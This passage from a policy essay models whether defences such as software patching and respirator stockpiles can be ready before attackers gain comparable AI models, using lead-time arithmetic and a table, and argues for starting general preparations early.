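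Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in software a power company uses. Finding, checking and reporting it are assumed to take 30 days. The repair takes 14 days, the average Anthropic gave in May, and the company installs it up to 90 days later at its quarterly update. L is then 134 days. The table also shows L if the company installs repairs in 50 days, the British government's old time, or in eight, its new time. For respirators, L is the 435 days from the COVID-19 pandemic.

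| Defence | L (days) | D halved (72 days) | D as measured (143 days) | D doubled (286 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, installed in 90 days | 134 | 62 late | 9 to spare | 152 to spare |
| Repair, installed in 50 days | 94 | 22 late | 49 to spare | 192 to spare |
| Repair, installed in 8 days | 52 | 20 to spare | 91 to spare | 234 to spare |
| Respirators | 435 | 363 late | 292 late | 149 late |

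If the power company updates its systems quarterly, it finishes installing the fix nine days before attackers can download a comparable model. It would finish too late if the report waited one more month for the maintainer, and for most of the flaws reported under Glasswing the wait may well have been longer than that. The nine-day margin also depends on nobody working out the flaw from the published fix, which attackers now often do within a day.

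Errors in D of this size are realistic. IAPS assumed a general lag of about seven months and expected Chinese models to match Mythos by November 2026 "or sooner". GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on several tests by the end of August, so a defender who had planned for November lost more than two months. Cutting the time from 50 days to eight does not change the outcome at the measured lag, but it keeps the repair on time if the lag halves.

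The respirators are late in every column. If the warning time W were longer, at 183 days (about the gap between OpenAI's first "High" and first "Critical" models for hacking), they would still arrive 109 days late at the measured lag. If the lag also doubled, they would arrive 34 days early. Without the longer warning or the doubled lag, a government has to order respirators about ten months before the warning to have them in time.

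### What to start early, and the risk of guessing wrong

Planners who start early may prepare for the wrong threat. Britain's preparations for influenza, for example, were of limited use against COVID-19. Software volunteers may likewise have spent much of 2026 on flaws that no criminal would have exploited. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. It also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Repairs may partly explain the low number of attacks, however, because a repaired flaw is less useful to attackers.

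Planners can reduce this risk by doing some of the work before they know the particular threat. The lead time is the sum of G, the time for work that is useful against many threats, and T, the time for work that has to wait until the threat is known. If planners finish the general work beforehand, the defence is late only when T > W + D. For a vaccine, G includes building the factory, and T includes developing the vaccine itself. For software, G includes hiring staff and testing the procedures for installing patches, while T is the time spent searching for a particular flaw, which often cannot start until defenders have the model that can find it.

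Encryption is a good test of this approach because some of the mathematics NIST chose may prove insecure. If researchers made the lattice attack practical, organisations would have to replace ML-KEM and ML-DSA soon after installing them. But an organisation that had listed everywhere it uses encryption, and could change the method without rebuilding its systems, would already have done most of the work of replacing them. NIST has also kept other designs available and dropped one candidate, HAWK, after Claude Mythos found a way to compromise it. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that cryptographers design their systems expecting that any method may one day fail.

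Governments should start now on respirator stocks, pathogen surveillance, vaccine factories and a law on DNA screening, because these all take about a year or more and are also useful against natural outbreaks. They should also require now that any device they buy has encryption that can be replaced, because they may be unable to add this feature later. They can wait until they know more before choosing a particular vaccine or doing most searches for particular flaws. Respirators are the least certain of these purchases. They age in storage, so governments have to keep replacing them, and they don't protect against a pathogen that spreads through food or water.
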